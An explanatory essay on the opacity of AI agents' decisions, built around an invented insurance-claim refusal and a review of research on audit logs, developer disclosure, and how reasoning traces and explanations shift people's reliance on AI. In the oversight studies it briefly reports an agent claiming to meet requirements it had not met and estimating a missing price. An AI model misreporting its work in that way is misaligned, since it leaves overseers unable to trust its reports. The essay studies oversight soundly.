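# Why AI agents' decisions are opaque, and what visibility into their data, policies and connections would have to show

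## AI agents, their decisions and the people who need to understand them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, with limited human supervision. The tools are software, such as a database search, a payment service or an email account. By mid-2026, organisations were using agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The study, produced for the Australian government, drew on talks with online marketplaces, insurers and other firms. People who run agents, rely on them or are affected by the results often cannot find out how or why an agent reached a decision. This is usually called opacity, and its causes are both technical and organisational.

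Researchers do not agree on what counts as an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty widely used products, used four tests rather than choosing a definition. A system had to do most of a task without continuous human input, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), be able to change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded tasks of different kinds. An insurer's claims agent would probably fail the last test but still count as an agent for most other writers.

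*Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from the AI developer Anthropic, makes a different distinction, between workflows and agents. Programmers fix the sequence of steps in a workflow in advance, whereas in an agent the model directs its own steps. This distinction matters more to anyone asking why a system did something. A workflow's code shows why the third step followed the second, but if the model chose the order, the reader has to look at what happened on that occasion.

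### How the loop works

Most current agents have a large language model at their centre, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text. The model cannot open a file or send a letter. Software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, does that in a repeating cycle:

1. The harness gives the model its context: the instructions, the task and the results of any earlier steps.
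2. The model produces a request for a particular tool, with the values to pass to it, such as a customer number.
3. The harness runs the tool, which may look something up, change a record or send a message.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the cycle begins again. It ends when the model produces a final answer or the run reaches a preset limit.

Additional software, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the agent's tools and often a memory. It may also contain checkpoints where the run stops until a person approves the next action. An approval rule in a staff handbook cannot halt an agent unless someone has connected it to the harness.

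Words such as "plan" and "choose" are shorthand in this literature. Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans" when its outputs are ones we would associate with planning if a person produced them, and they draw no conclusion about the agent's understanding or intent.

### From a single prediction to a run of steps

Much of the research on explaining AI grew up around a simpler object. A bank's model takes in an applicant's details, *x*, and returns an estimate of risk, *y*. The whole event is *y = f(x)*, and an explanation tells the reader which details moved the estimate. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, contrast this with an agent's run, which they write as a trajectory:

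τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

At each step, the agent has an internal state s, takes an action a and receives an observation o. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence of steps. The natural questions also change, to why the agent chose a particular tool at that point, given what it had already read, and why a wrong belief from an early step survived to the end.

Their experiments suggest how early errors spread. They took an agent's runs on 50 airline customer-service tasks and had a second AI model mark each run for faults without knowing whether it had succeeded. The second model marked 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones for losing track of the facts, meaning that the agent's picture of the booking drifted away from the actual booking. The sample is small, the marker was itself a language model, and a correlation cannot show what caused any particular run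 to fail. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the agent's loop, since each result becomes part of the material for the next step.

Another practical difference is that an agent can do harm directly, whereas chatbots often do harm when a person acts on their text, as Staufer and colleagues point out. For example, an agent can send a refusal without anyone reading it first.

### A refused travel claim

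The following case is an invention, though nothing in it is exotic.

An insurer runs a claims agent built on another company's language model. A customer submits a travel claim for €1,840. The agent reads the customer's file, retrieves the policy wording and requests a fraud score from another vendor's agent. It receives a score of 0.81, applies a refusal threshold of 0.75 and sends the customer a refusal.

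Other facts come out later. The file contained a second customer's records because of a mistaken merge, and without that error the score would have been 0.62. Someone had lowered the refusal threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 a week before the decision. A written rule requires human approval for refusals above €1,500, but the log has no record of approval being given or withheld. The scoring model was trained on past fraud investigations that were concentrated in certain postcodes.

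The refusal needed both the merge and the lowered threshold. A score of 0.62 would have passed under either threshold, and 0.81, the score with the wrong records in the file, would have passed under the old threshold of 0.85. An investigator who found only the merge or only the lowered threshold could therefore sincerely report having found the cause. No one can tell from these facts whether the postcodes added to either score, or by how much.

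Real insurers mostly keep a person closer to the decision. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, gathered answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. According to Insurance Business' *One in four consumers unconvinced by insurers' use of AI*, the supervisor also found that human review remains central to claims handling. At Allianz Partners, agents have cut processing from days to minutes while people still make the decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. The invented insurer also requires human review of refusals above €1,500, but it cannot show that the review took place.

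### Five terms that overlap in everyday use

The vocabulary has been confused for some time. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) quotes a British parliamentary inquiry whose expert witnesses sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Five terms need to be distinguished, because an organisation can have what one term describes and lack what the next describes.

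*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand how a model's internal workings produce its output. A decision tree with five branches is highly interpretable because a reader can trace the path to its answer, which isn't possible with a large language model. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, use the word more broadly, for what a given person can gain and use from a system's explanations and disclosures together. The question in their title applies to any of these terms, since what an engineer can follow may mean nothing to a claimant.

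An *explanation* is an account, given to a person, of why a decision came out as it did. "We refused your claim because its fraud score was above our limit" is an explanation. It is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produced the decision, though it leaves out the merged file and the change of threshold. A letter citing a missing receipt might have sounded more reasonable to the customer, but it would have been false.

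*Visibility* is access to information about what an agent did, with what, for whom and under which rules. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan proposes three sources of it: identifiers that tell other parties they are dealing with an agent, monitoring while the agent runs, and logs for later review. A claims manager has visibility if they can open the *execution trace*, the surrounding software's ordered record of inputs, tool calls and outputs, and find the request to the scoring agent and the 0.81 it returned. The customer, who has only the letter, has almost none. Reading such a record doesn't require understanding the inside of a model, so people can have visibility into an agent without being able to interpret its model.

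The claims manager may see a great deal and still be unable to prove much. *Auditability* means leaving enough trustworthy evidence for someone else to check a decision and assign responsibility. The log contains nothing about approval, so an outsider checking the approval rule cannot tell whether nobody approved the refusal or somebody did and no record survived. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a third possible verdict, undecidable, alongside "comply" and "violate". Logging more of the other events would not help. Records can also fall short in other ways.

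*Accountability* means that compliance can be determined and someone can be made to answer for a violation. In the travel case, if there was a breach, an identifiable person or firm would have to admit it and correct the decision. Nian and colleagues hold that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability", which seems clearly right for the approval rule. But auditability does not guarantee accountability, because an insurer could keep a perfect record of a wrongful refusal while its contracts let each company in the chain blame another.

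### Who asks, and what they ask

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in an agent's decision. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, sort stakeholders into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Tomsett and colleagues add examiners, such as auditors, who often enter only after a complaint. With auditors included, the travel case has at least these:

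| Stakeholder | In the travel case | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company behind the language model; the vendor of the scoring agent | Does the system work as intended, and where does it fail? |
| Deploying organisation | The insurer | Does the agent keep to the law and to the rules we set? |
| User | Claims staff who work with the agent | When can I act on its output, and when should I check it? |
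| Affected person | The customer | Why did this happen to me, and how can I contest it? |
| Auditor | An outside examiner of the insurer's records | Can I establish what happened from the evidence? |
| Regulator | The insurance supervisor | Did the firm comply, and who answers if it did not? |

One person can hold several of these roles. The table leaves out data-subjects, Tomsett and colleagues' term for the people whose personal data was used to train a model. In the travel case, they are the policyholders whose past investigations helped train the scoring model to detect fraud, and they may not know it.

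Langer and colleagues found more than a hundred publications that present explainable AI as a way to meet such needs, but most offered no empirical evidence that it does. The needs also conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors often require rigorous documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. The conflict is sharper in Tomsett and colleagues' example of a loan refusal, where the applicant wants to know how to get a better score and the lender fears that applicants who know will game the system. A fraud score makes that fear worse, because a full account of what raises the score would also help fraudsters.

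The refused customer starts with the least information. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people affected by automated decisions need to know, argues that current explanations rarely meet those needs. This customer would want to know why the insurer refused the claim, what information it used, and how to have the decision reviewed. A customer with no reason to suspect a merged file won't ask about one, so it is more useful to ask, "What did you have on file about me, and is all of it mine?" The customer would also ask whether a person had looked at the claim. In a survey by the insurance software firm Guidewire, reported by Insurance Business, 47% of consumers were uncomfortable with AI deciding claims or setting their value without human intervention.

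The insurer has to ask about this refusal and all the others like it. How did another customer's records get into the file, and how many more files have the same fault? Who lowered the threshold, and on what authority? Which customers have since had claims refused on scores between 0.75 and 0.85 that would have passed a week earlier? Did anyone approve this refusal? What did the scoring vendor's agent receive and do before it returned 0.81? The insurer may not be able to answer that last question from its own systems.

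A European regulator would start from EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), which interprets existing insurance law for AI systems. According to Linklaters' summary, *EU insurance supervisor guides firms on managing AI risks*, insurers should keep records of training data and modelling methods, make reasonable efforts to remove bias from data, and explain outcomes in a form that suits the recipient. Where a system is too complex to explain fully, they should use stronger guardrails and more human oversight. The regulator would therefore ask the insurer to show that a person approved the refusal of €1,840 and to explain why the log does not record the approval. It would ask whether people in the heavily investigated postcodes receive higher fraud scores than their conduct warrants. It would also ask which of the insurer, the model developer and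 the scoring vendor is responsible for the letter, since all three were involved in it.

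## Why agent decisions are opaque, and to whom

In the travel case, the customer, the insurer and the scoring vendor each lack part of the explanation, for different reasons. In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) separates three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between learned mathematics and human reasoning. The article predates today's agents and deals with systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, credit scoring and card fraud detection, so it fits the scoring model well but the agent that acted on the score less well.

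### Three sources of opacity

*Secrecy* means that a company or a state knows the answer and chooses not to give it. The insurer could tell the customer that it refuses claims with a fraud score above 0.75, and that the limit was 0.85 a week earlier. It may stay silent for the legitimate reason that a published limit helps fraudsters, or because the change is awkward to defend, and an outsider cannot tell which.

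When the barrier is a *lack of technical knowledge*, the information is available but the reader cannot use it. If the insurer sent customers the whole execution trace, most would struggle to find the request to the scoring agent, or to tell whether 0.81 is a probability, a rank or a point on the vendor's own scale. Claims staff may struggle almost as much. Training helps, as does having an expert read the trace for the customer.

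The *mismatch* comes from how machine-learning models are made. A training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the scoring model's outputs fit past cases. Nobody writes the model's rules, and nothing in training makes the numbers correspond to reasons a fraud investigator would recognise. The vendor's engineers could print every number in the model and still be unable to explain in a sentence why this file scored 0.81.

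The mismatch between a model's arithmetic and what people can follow tends to get the most attention, and it can be used to justify secrecy. But the difficulty of the mathematics is no reason to exclude outside examiners. If the engineers cannot follow the arithmetic either, an examiner with the same access is hardly worse placed than they are.

It also explains only part of the travel case. Someone who understood the scoring model perfectly would still know nothing about the merge, the lowered threshold or the missing approval, because these are facts about records, settings and office procedure. Only the question about postcodes depends on the model's mathematics, and an examiner could learn a lot about that by comparing scores across postcodes, without looking inside the model.

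### What agents add

An agent may take dozens of steps, and the step that matters can be a long way from the result. Even if a firm discloses the full record, its length can keep readers from understanding the decision. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed people who build systems of several cooperating agents. One of them complained that such systems "talk a lot" and produce so much information that it is hard to keep track of what is going on, and wanted a way to jump to the relevant part of the exchange.

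The agent's context also changes at every step. Another builder in the study wanted to see that context at every moment, since "that's where some corruption could happen". Suppose a clerk separates the merged records the day after the refusal and keeps no copy of the earlier version. The file would then look correct, and rerunning the claim would give a score of 0.62 and no refusal. The insurer could neither reproduce nor explain the original decision.

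Control of an agent is often split between the company that makes the model, the platform that turns it into a product and the organisation that deploys it. Staufer and colleagues describe a typical case, the Breeze agents from the business-software company HubSpot. HubSpot supplies templates for its customers to fill in, and OpenAI supplies the underlying models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of the agents, and its customers cannot inspect the model's behaviour. Breeze asks for a person's approval before it acts by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a database record changes, can run in the background without approval. An insurer with a written approval rule would need to know whether its own agent was set up to ask for approval or to run without it.

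Some firms control and see more of their agent systems than others. OpenAI, for example, controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, and can see the setting in which it runs. But like every other developer in the survey, it has limited control over what happens when the agent uses an outside tool.

Split control gets in the way of a test that would otherwise be very informative. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define the causal contribution of a party *p* to a harm as:

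κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here ω is the harmful event, τ is the run that took place, and τ₋ₚ is an imagined run without *p*'s relevant decisions but otherwise as similar as possible. The same calculation works for single decisions. If the claims agent always applies its threshold, restoring the old threshold lowers the probability of a refusal from 1 to 0, and so does undoing the merge instead. Each decision scores 1, which makes a total of 2, so the values are not shares of the blame.

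The insurer can do the first calculation alone, but for the second it needs the vendor to score the corrected file with the model version that was running that day. Hu and colleagues accept that κ is a theoretical anchor that no one observes directly. Investigators would have to approximate it from traces, replays and controlled experiments, and in a split system, several firms hold the materials needed for these.

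In the travel case, the obstacles fall roughly like this:

| Stakeholder | What they cannot easily find out | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Which fraud limit the insurer applied, and that it had just changed | Secrecy; with the trace in hand, lack of technical knowledge |
| Claims staff | What a score of 0.81 means and how far to rely on it | Lack of technical knowledge |
| Insurer | What the vendor's agent received and did before it returned 0.81 | Split control; the vendor's secrecy |
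| Scoring vendor | That the file held two people's records, and what the insurer did with the score | Split control |
| Language-model developer | That its model had any part in refusing this claim | Split control |
| Auditor | Whether anyone approved the refusal | No record either way |
| Regulator | Whether the postcodes raised the score | The vendor's secrecy; the mismatch |

The auditor's difficulty is that the evidence is missing, which is not one of Burrell's three forms of opacity. It doesn't involve learned mathematics, and it can arise even when nobody is hiding anything and the auditor is an expert.

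### When the supplier cannot see either

In the table, the company behind the model knows almost nothing about what the model did. A much more serious case shows that this can happen in practice.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The US military command for the region was using Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. Maven uses Anthropic's model Claude, along with other AI tools, to generate targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike: "we don't know exactly how these models were used."

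Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision, and thought that this principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web rightly finds the two statements hard to reconcile. Amodei could know what Anthropic's terms required, but by his own account Anthropic could not see whether anyone followed them that day. The insurer is in a similar position with its approval rule, except that it owns the log.

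None of this establishes that Claude contributed to the strike. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the military used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the attack on Iran. That report concerns the whole campaign, not the school specifically. A discussion on the radio programme Science Friday called AI's role unclear and noted that, according to the *New York Times*, US officials thought it unlikely that AI was to blame.

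Official findings had not settled the matter by late June. Pamuk and Singh (2026) noted in *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault* that an initial internal investigation had indicated US forces were likely responsible. The Pentagon had since raised the investigation to a higher level but had not acknowledged any preliminary findings.

State secrecy is the obstacle in this case, and it shuts out the supplier too. Civilian suppliers can see just as little, for better reasons. Most policyholders would not want a model developer reading their claims files, and an insurer may well insist on a contract that prevents it. But a regulator who asks the model developer about the refusal may then find that the developer has no information to give.

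### What developers publish

An insurer choosing a platform, or a journalist investigating one, has to start from what developers make public. Staufer and colleagues measured this for the thirty products in their index. They filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, covering the product itself, the company behind it, its technical capabilities, its autonomy and controls, its interactions with other systems, and its safety and evaluation.

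The researchers used only public information, such as documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. Where possible they opened accounts and looked at the interfaces, but they did not test how the agents behaved. Seven of them divided the work by type of field rather than by product, so the same expert judged the same question for all thirty agents, and at least one colleague checked each entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the thirty sent substantive comments. The results describe the market at the end of 2025, and these products change quickly.

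Eight of the 45 fields recorded for each of the thirty agents concern safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries, compared with about one in twelve of the other 1,110. Developers are evidently much more willing to describe what their agents can do than to publish how they checked them.

Enterprise agents, the kind an insurer would buy, lacked public information in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Individual products differed even more. Anthropic's Claude Code had public information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in one.

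The index also covers what agents show of their own runs. Ten of the thirty showed detailed action traces and the model's visible reasoning, while six showed only summarised reasoning without the detailed tool calls. For many enterprise agents, it was unclear from public sources whether customers could monitor individual runs. A claims manager reading a detailed trace would see the request to the scoring agent and the 0.81 that came back. A summary might reduce both to "checked the claim for fraud", which is true but would not help anyone find out what went wrong.

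In the index, the researchers wrote "None found" when they could not find any information about a feature and "None" only when they had confirmed that it was absent. A developer may run safety tests but keep the results private, share them only with business customers under a confidentiality agreement, or publish them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two that the researchers covered. The figure of 135 therefore measures disclosure and is not a count of missing safeguards.

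The silence is still informative, because a developer with good test results had four weeks to point to them and would have needed little effort to do so. Even if a safeguard exists, an insurer cannot rely on it without being able to see it.

Conversely, developers can publish safety claims without evidence to support them. Half of the agents' developers refer to a safety framework, but a framework is a promise about conduct, not evidence that the developer kept it. HubSpot discloses that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but doesn't give the method or the results. That disclosure could still count as a "yes" on a form that asks about third-party testing.

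### What builders think others want to see

More disclosure would help only if it gave each reader something they could use. Naik and colleagues asked thirteen employees of one large technology company what transparency means in systems with several agents. Eight had technical jobs and five had roles such as product management or design. All had built at least a working prototype and used it in their daily work.

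For developers, the participants wanted a detailed view of what information an agent fetched, which tool it picked and why, and what passed between the agents and in what order. One participant compared this to an audit log of events, because each message in such a system can set off the next action, and the order may explain why an agent acted as it did.

Participants wanted users to get much less detail and a clearer account of the system's limits. One pointed out that companies list what a product can do and very rarely what it cannot. Others suggested giving users a plain summary of the system's purpose, or showing the agents' exchanges as a group chat or flow diagram. Another had tried having the system estimate its own confidence in each reply, and had considered letting users hide replies below a chosen level. A few doubted that users needed much yet. One thought it "too early" for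 transparency aimed at a broad public, and would start with the people who have to find the bugs.

For auditors and compliance staff, participants emphasised which data went into an answer, what the system did with that data, and whether the licence and privacy rules allowed it. They also mentioned model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's training data, intended uses and known weaknesses.

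These wishes conflict, as Naik and colleagues note. A trace made for a developer can overwhelm a user, while a summary made for a user can leave out what an audit needs. This is a reason to keep the full record and prepare shorter versions from it, because the insurer can summarize a trace for the customer, but nobody can reconstruct the trace from the summary.

The "catch-22" in the paper's title comes from a single participant. Organisations need transparency before they can rely on a multi-agent system for long, but when they first consider one, they mostly want proof that it works. They ask for transparency later, when they already depend on the system. Another participant said that developers similarly start to think about transparency when something goes wrong.

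A firm can add a log after a scandal, but the log will not cover the decisions that caused it. If the insurer starts recording approvals tomorrow, the refusal of the €1,840 claim will remain just as uncertain.

The study's detail is useful, but its sample is too narrow to generalise from. Everyone interviewed builds these systems, so its account of what users and auditors want is based on what builders believe. No refused claimant or working auditor took part. All thirteen participants work for the same employer, which the paper does not name, and some were recruited through colleagues' recommendations. Three of the five authors are at Microsoft Research, and the lead author did the work during an internship there.

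### Whether opacity explains distrust

Hu and colleagues argue that opacity is already slowing the spread of agents. They say that people and organisations hesitate to hand over important decisions because agents leave no traceable record of how they reach them, and that when harm occurs, each party can blame another. This account is plausible and fits the travel case, but the survey figures they cite measure other things.

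In a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 23% of respondents were scaling up agents and another 39% were experimenting with them. PwC reported that 79% of senior executives said their companies were already adopting agents. These adoption figures are fairly high, so they don't fit well with an argument that companies are reluctant to use agents. Deloitte's description of agents as spreading faster than the safeguards around them is about governance. All three firms sell advice on AI to the kinds of companies they survey, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

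A company might hold back from adopting an agent because it cannot trace the agent's decisions, or because the agent makes too many mistakes, costs too much or does not work with its older software. Adoption figures do not distinguish between these reasons. The participant who described the catch-22 would put reliability first, at least at the start, which does not fit well with the idea that missing records are the main obstacle to adoption.

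The evidence about consumers has a similar weakness. Guidewire sells software to insurers, and its survey found many people uneasy about AI deciding claims alone. The survey asked about the absence of a person, and people who object to that may object just as strongly when they can see the full execution trace.

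## Whether seeing more makes trust better placed

If seeing more of an agent makes people trust it more, that is an improvement only if the agent deserves the trust. An insurer whose staff believe every refusal an agent issues is worse off than one whose staff question the mistaken refusals and accept the rest. Researchers have measured several different things as "trust", and a change to a system can improve one while harming another.

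### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Much of the research on trust in automation still uses this definition, which comes from a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See. *Trustworthiness* refers to the properties of the system that would justify that attitude, such as being right nearly all the time.

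*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, points out that someone may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. A claims handler with a long queue may let through refusals they privately doubt.

Trust is *well placed* when a person trusts a system's right outputs and not its wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis call the corresponding behaviour appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. People can fail by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting right advice (under-reliance). Anything that only makes people more likely to agree with the AI reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. A rise in trust or agreement therefore can't show by itself that trust has become better placed.

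### The argument from visibility to trust

Written out in steps, the usual case for visibility goes like this:

1. People distrust what they cannot see into.
2. Seeing more of a system leads people to understand it.
3. Understanding a system lets people tell its good decisions from its bad ones.
4. So visibility makes trust well placed.

The claim about distrust gives companies a motive to open up their systems, but the conclusion could be true without it. The conclusion depends mainly on whether seeing leads to understanding, and whether understanding leads to good judgement. There is also an unstated final step, because a person who can spot a bad decision still has to act on it.

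The surveys are inconclusive about distrust, but an experiment adds some evidence. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisors answered each dilemma and gave reasons. The researchers had built the advisors from each person's answers to a values questionnaire. One advisor was designed to match both the person's likely decision and their reasons, another only the decision, and the third only the reasons.

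When choosing whom to ask for advice, people most often (40% of the time) picked the advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They then read descriptions of new tasks and said which advisor, if any, they would use. They chose no advisor 12% of the time for consultation and 38% of the time for letting an advisor act on their behalf.

Many of these people still refused to hand over control after reading every advisor's reasons. The tasks were hypothetical, and the study had no opaque advisor for comparison, so it can't show how much worse one would have done. But together with the Guidewire survey, it suggests that part of the reluctance is about giving up control, and that a better display would not change that part.

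### From seeing to understanding

Many current models produce a *reasoning trace*, which is working written in ordinary language before the answer. It differs from an execution trace, which the surrounding software records. Reasoning traces can be very long, and *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites one small model that averages more than 15,000 tokens, or word fragments, on mathematical questions.

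Felder and colleagues tested whether people understand such text better when software organises it. Eighteen participants from varied backgrounds read some traces as raw text and explored others through two interactive displays, which grouped the steps into phases, summarised them and let readers click to see the original wording. With the displays, people described the model's strategy more accurately and with less effort. The raw version contained all the same material, so access to a text does not guarantee understanding of it. Understanding the text better also does not establish that it reflects what produced the answer.

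In ordinary work, people often don't read the whole record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which seventeen developers said they oversaw agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb. It also summarises a study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm, using an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Half of the people affected noticed, but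 none of them found the right answer.

These people knew agents and had the record on the screen, but many looked mainly at the final result and opened the details only if something seemed odd. That is a sensible way to save time, but it misses errors when the result looks normal, as it does in a refusal letter that quotes a fraud score of 0.81 and a limit of 0.75.

### From understanding to good judgement

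In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) directly tested whether explanations help people judge an AI's answers. They recruited high-school graduates, who would know some science but probably not enough to check the answers. Each participant judged whether the AI had correctly answered eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

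Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the AI's answer. Each of the other four saw the answer with either the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
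| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative", because they increase acceptance whether the answer is right or wrong. The one-sided explanation roughly fits that description. The reasoning trace does not. People who read it accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. (The paper's precision and recall figures imply that people accepted 53% of wrong answers with no explanation and 55% with the trace, so even the direction of the difference depends on which figures one uses. Either way, it is far smaller than the margin of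 error, which is about ten points each way.)

The introduction to the paper goes further and states that traces and explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were in fact wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted)

By that definition, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 47% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. With the trace, they would accept 75 right ones and 54 wrong ones, which lowers that share to 42%. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues suggest that people who knew little about the subject could not tell right from wrong when they saw only the answer. That may well be true, but it implies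 that the explanations helped.

The significance tests are inconclusive. Each compares the for-and-against group with another group, so none compares the trace with no explanation. Two of the twelve tests on people's judgements were significant. The for-and-against group judged more accurately than the answer-only group (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group (p = 0.017). Twelve independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance nearly half the time. Arguments for and against look like the most promising format in the study, though readers of the trace matched that group's overall accuracy of 60.4%.

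Another finding from the study casts more doubt on the idea that understanding leads to good judgement. After each problem, participants reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When the trace had helped, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When it had not, they accepted only 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct. A feeling of understanding was a poor guide to whether the AI was right, and confusion was a somewhat better one, perhaps because the AI's working is harder to follow on the problems it gets wrong.

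People also rated the one-sided explanations most helpful, at 83%, and the traces least helpful, at 57%. A separate model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, knowing only the question and the answer. An insurer that chose its customer explanations by satisfaction scores would probably end up with similar ones.

### A reasonable process with a mistake inside

The later studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues show how people come to accept a wrong result after looking at how the agent reached it. In the second study, participants checked finished tasks using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linking its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listing what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People correctly judged 39% of the faulty results with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each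 format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

Participants who accepted a wrong result often said the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps were logical, "so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart of the refused travel claim could lead people to make the same mistake, because the sequence of steps was sound. The errors were in the information used at those steps, specifically whose records were in the file and what number someone had entered as the limit.

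For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants used both this and the standard display. Their accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the standard one, but with so few people the difference is too uncertain to mean much. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard one.

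Confidence rose more clearly, but among people who had accepted a wrong answer. Their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks may partly explain this, because they appeared wherever the agent wrote that it had met a requirement, even if it had not. Both interfaces included a trace, so the study compared two ways of showing the agent's work and did not test the effect of showing it at all. Even so, a supervisor who is more confident in a wrong answer is less likely to check it again.

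### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

A human reviewer is most useful when they have information the system lacks. A claims handler who had heard about a mistaken merge would have had good reason to overrule the refusal, whatever the agent's reasoning looked like.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this situation with 752 participants, who played hiring managers and predicted which candidates a company had hired. In the first twenty rounds, they and the AI saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next twenty, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so. Participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, then made a final decision.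 They earned money for each correct decision.

In the rounds where people knew more than the AI, the group that saw none of its reasoning agreed with it 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the group that saw brief reasoning and 81.7% for the group that saw extensive reasoning. Length made little difference, so an organisation could not prevent this rise in agreement by showing a shorter version.

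Agreeing with the AI more is not necessarily worse, since the AI was often right, so Chen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improved once people had the extra rating. It rose by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. They conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning makes people use less of what they know, which is probably partly right. But each figure is the change between two phases, and the reasoning had already modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when agreeing with the AI was usually a good idea. The gains must be smaller partly because people who saw reasoning started from higher accuracy.

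The two findings are consistent. Seeing the AI's reasoning made people follow it more, which helped when the AI was the better judge and hurt when the people were. It didn't help them notice which situation they were in, even though the researchers had told them.

### What the physicians preferred

A study of doctors had more favourable results. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge AI outputs for 315 medical cases. The outputs came from OpenAI's o3 model with tools such as literature search and image analysis, the same model with its tools switched off, and GPT-4o, an older model that gave answers without reasoning.

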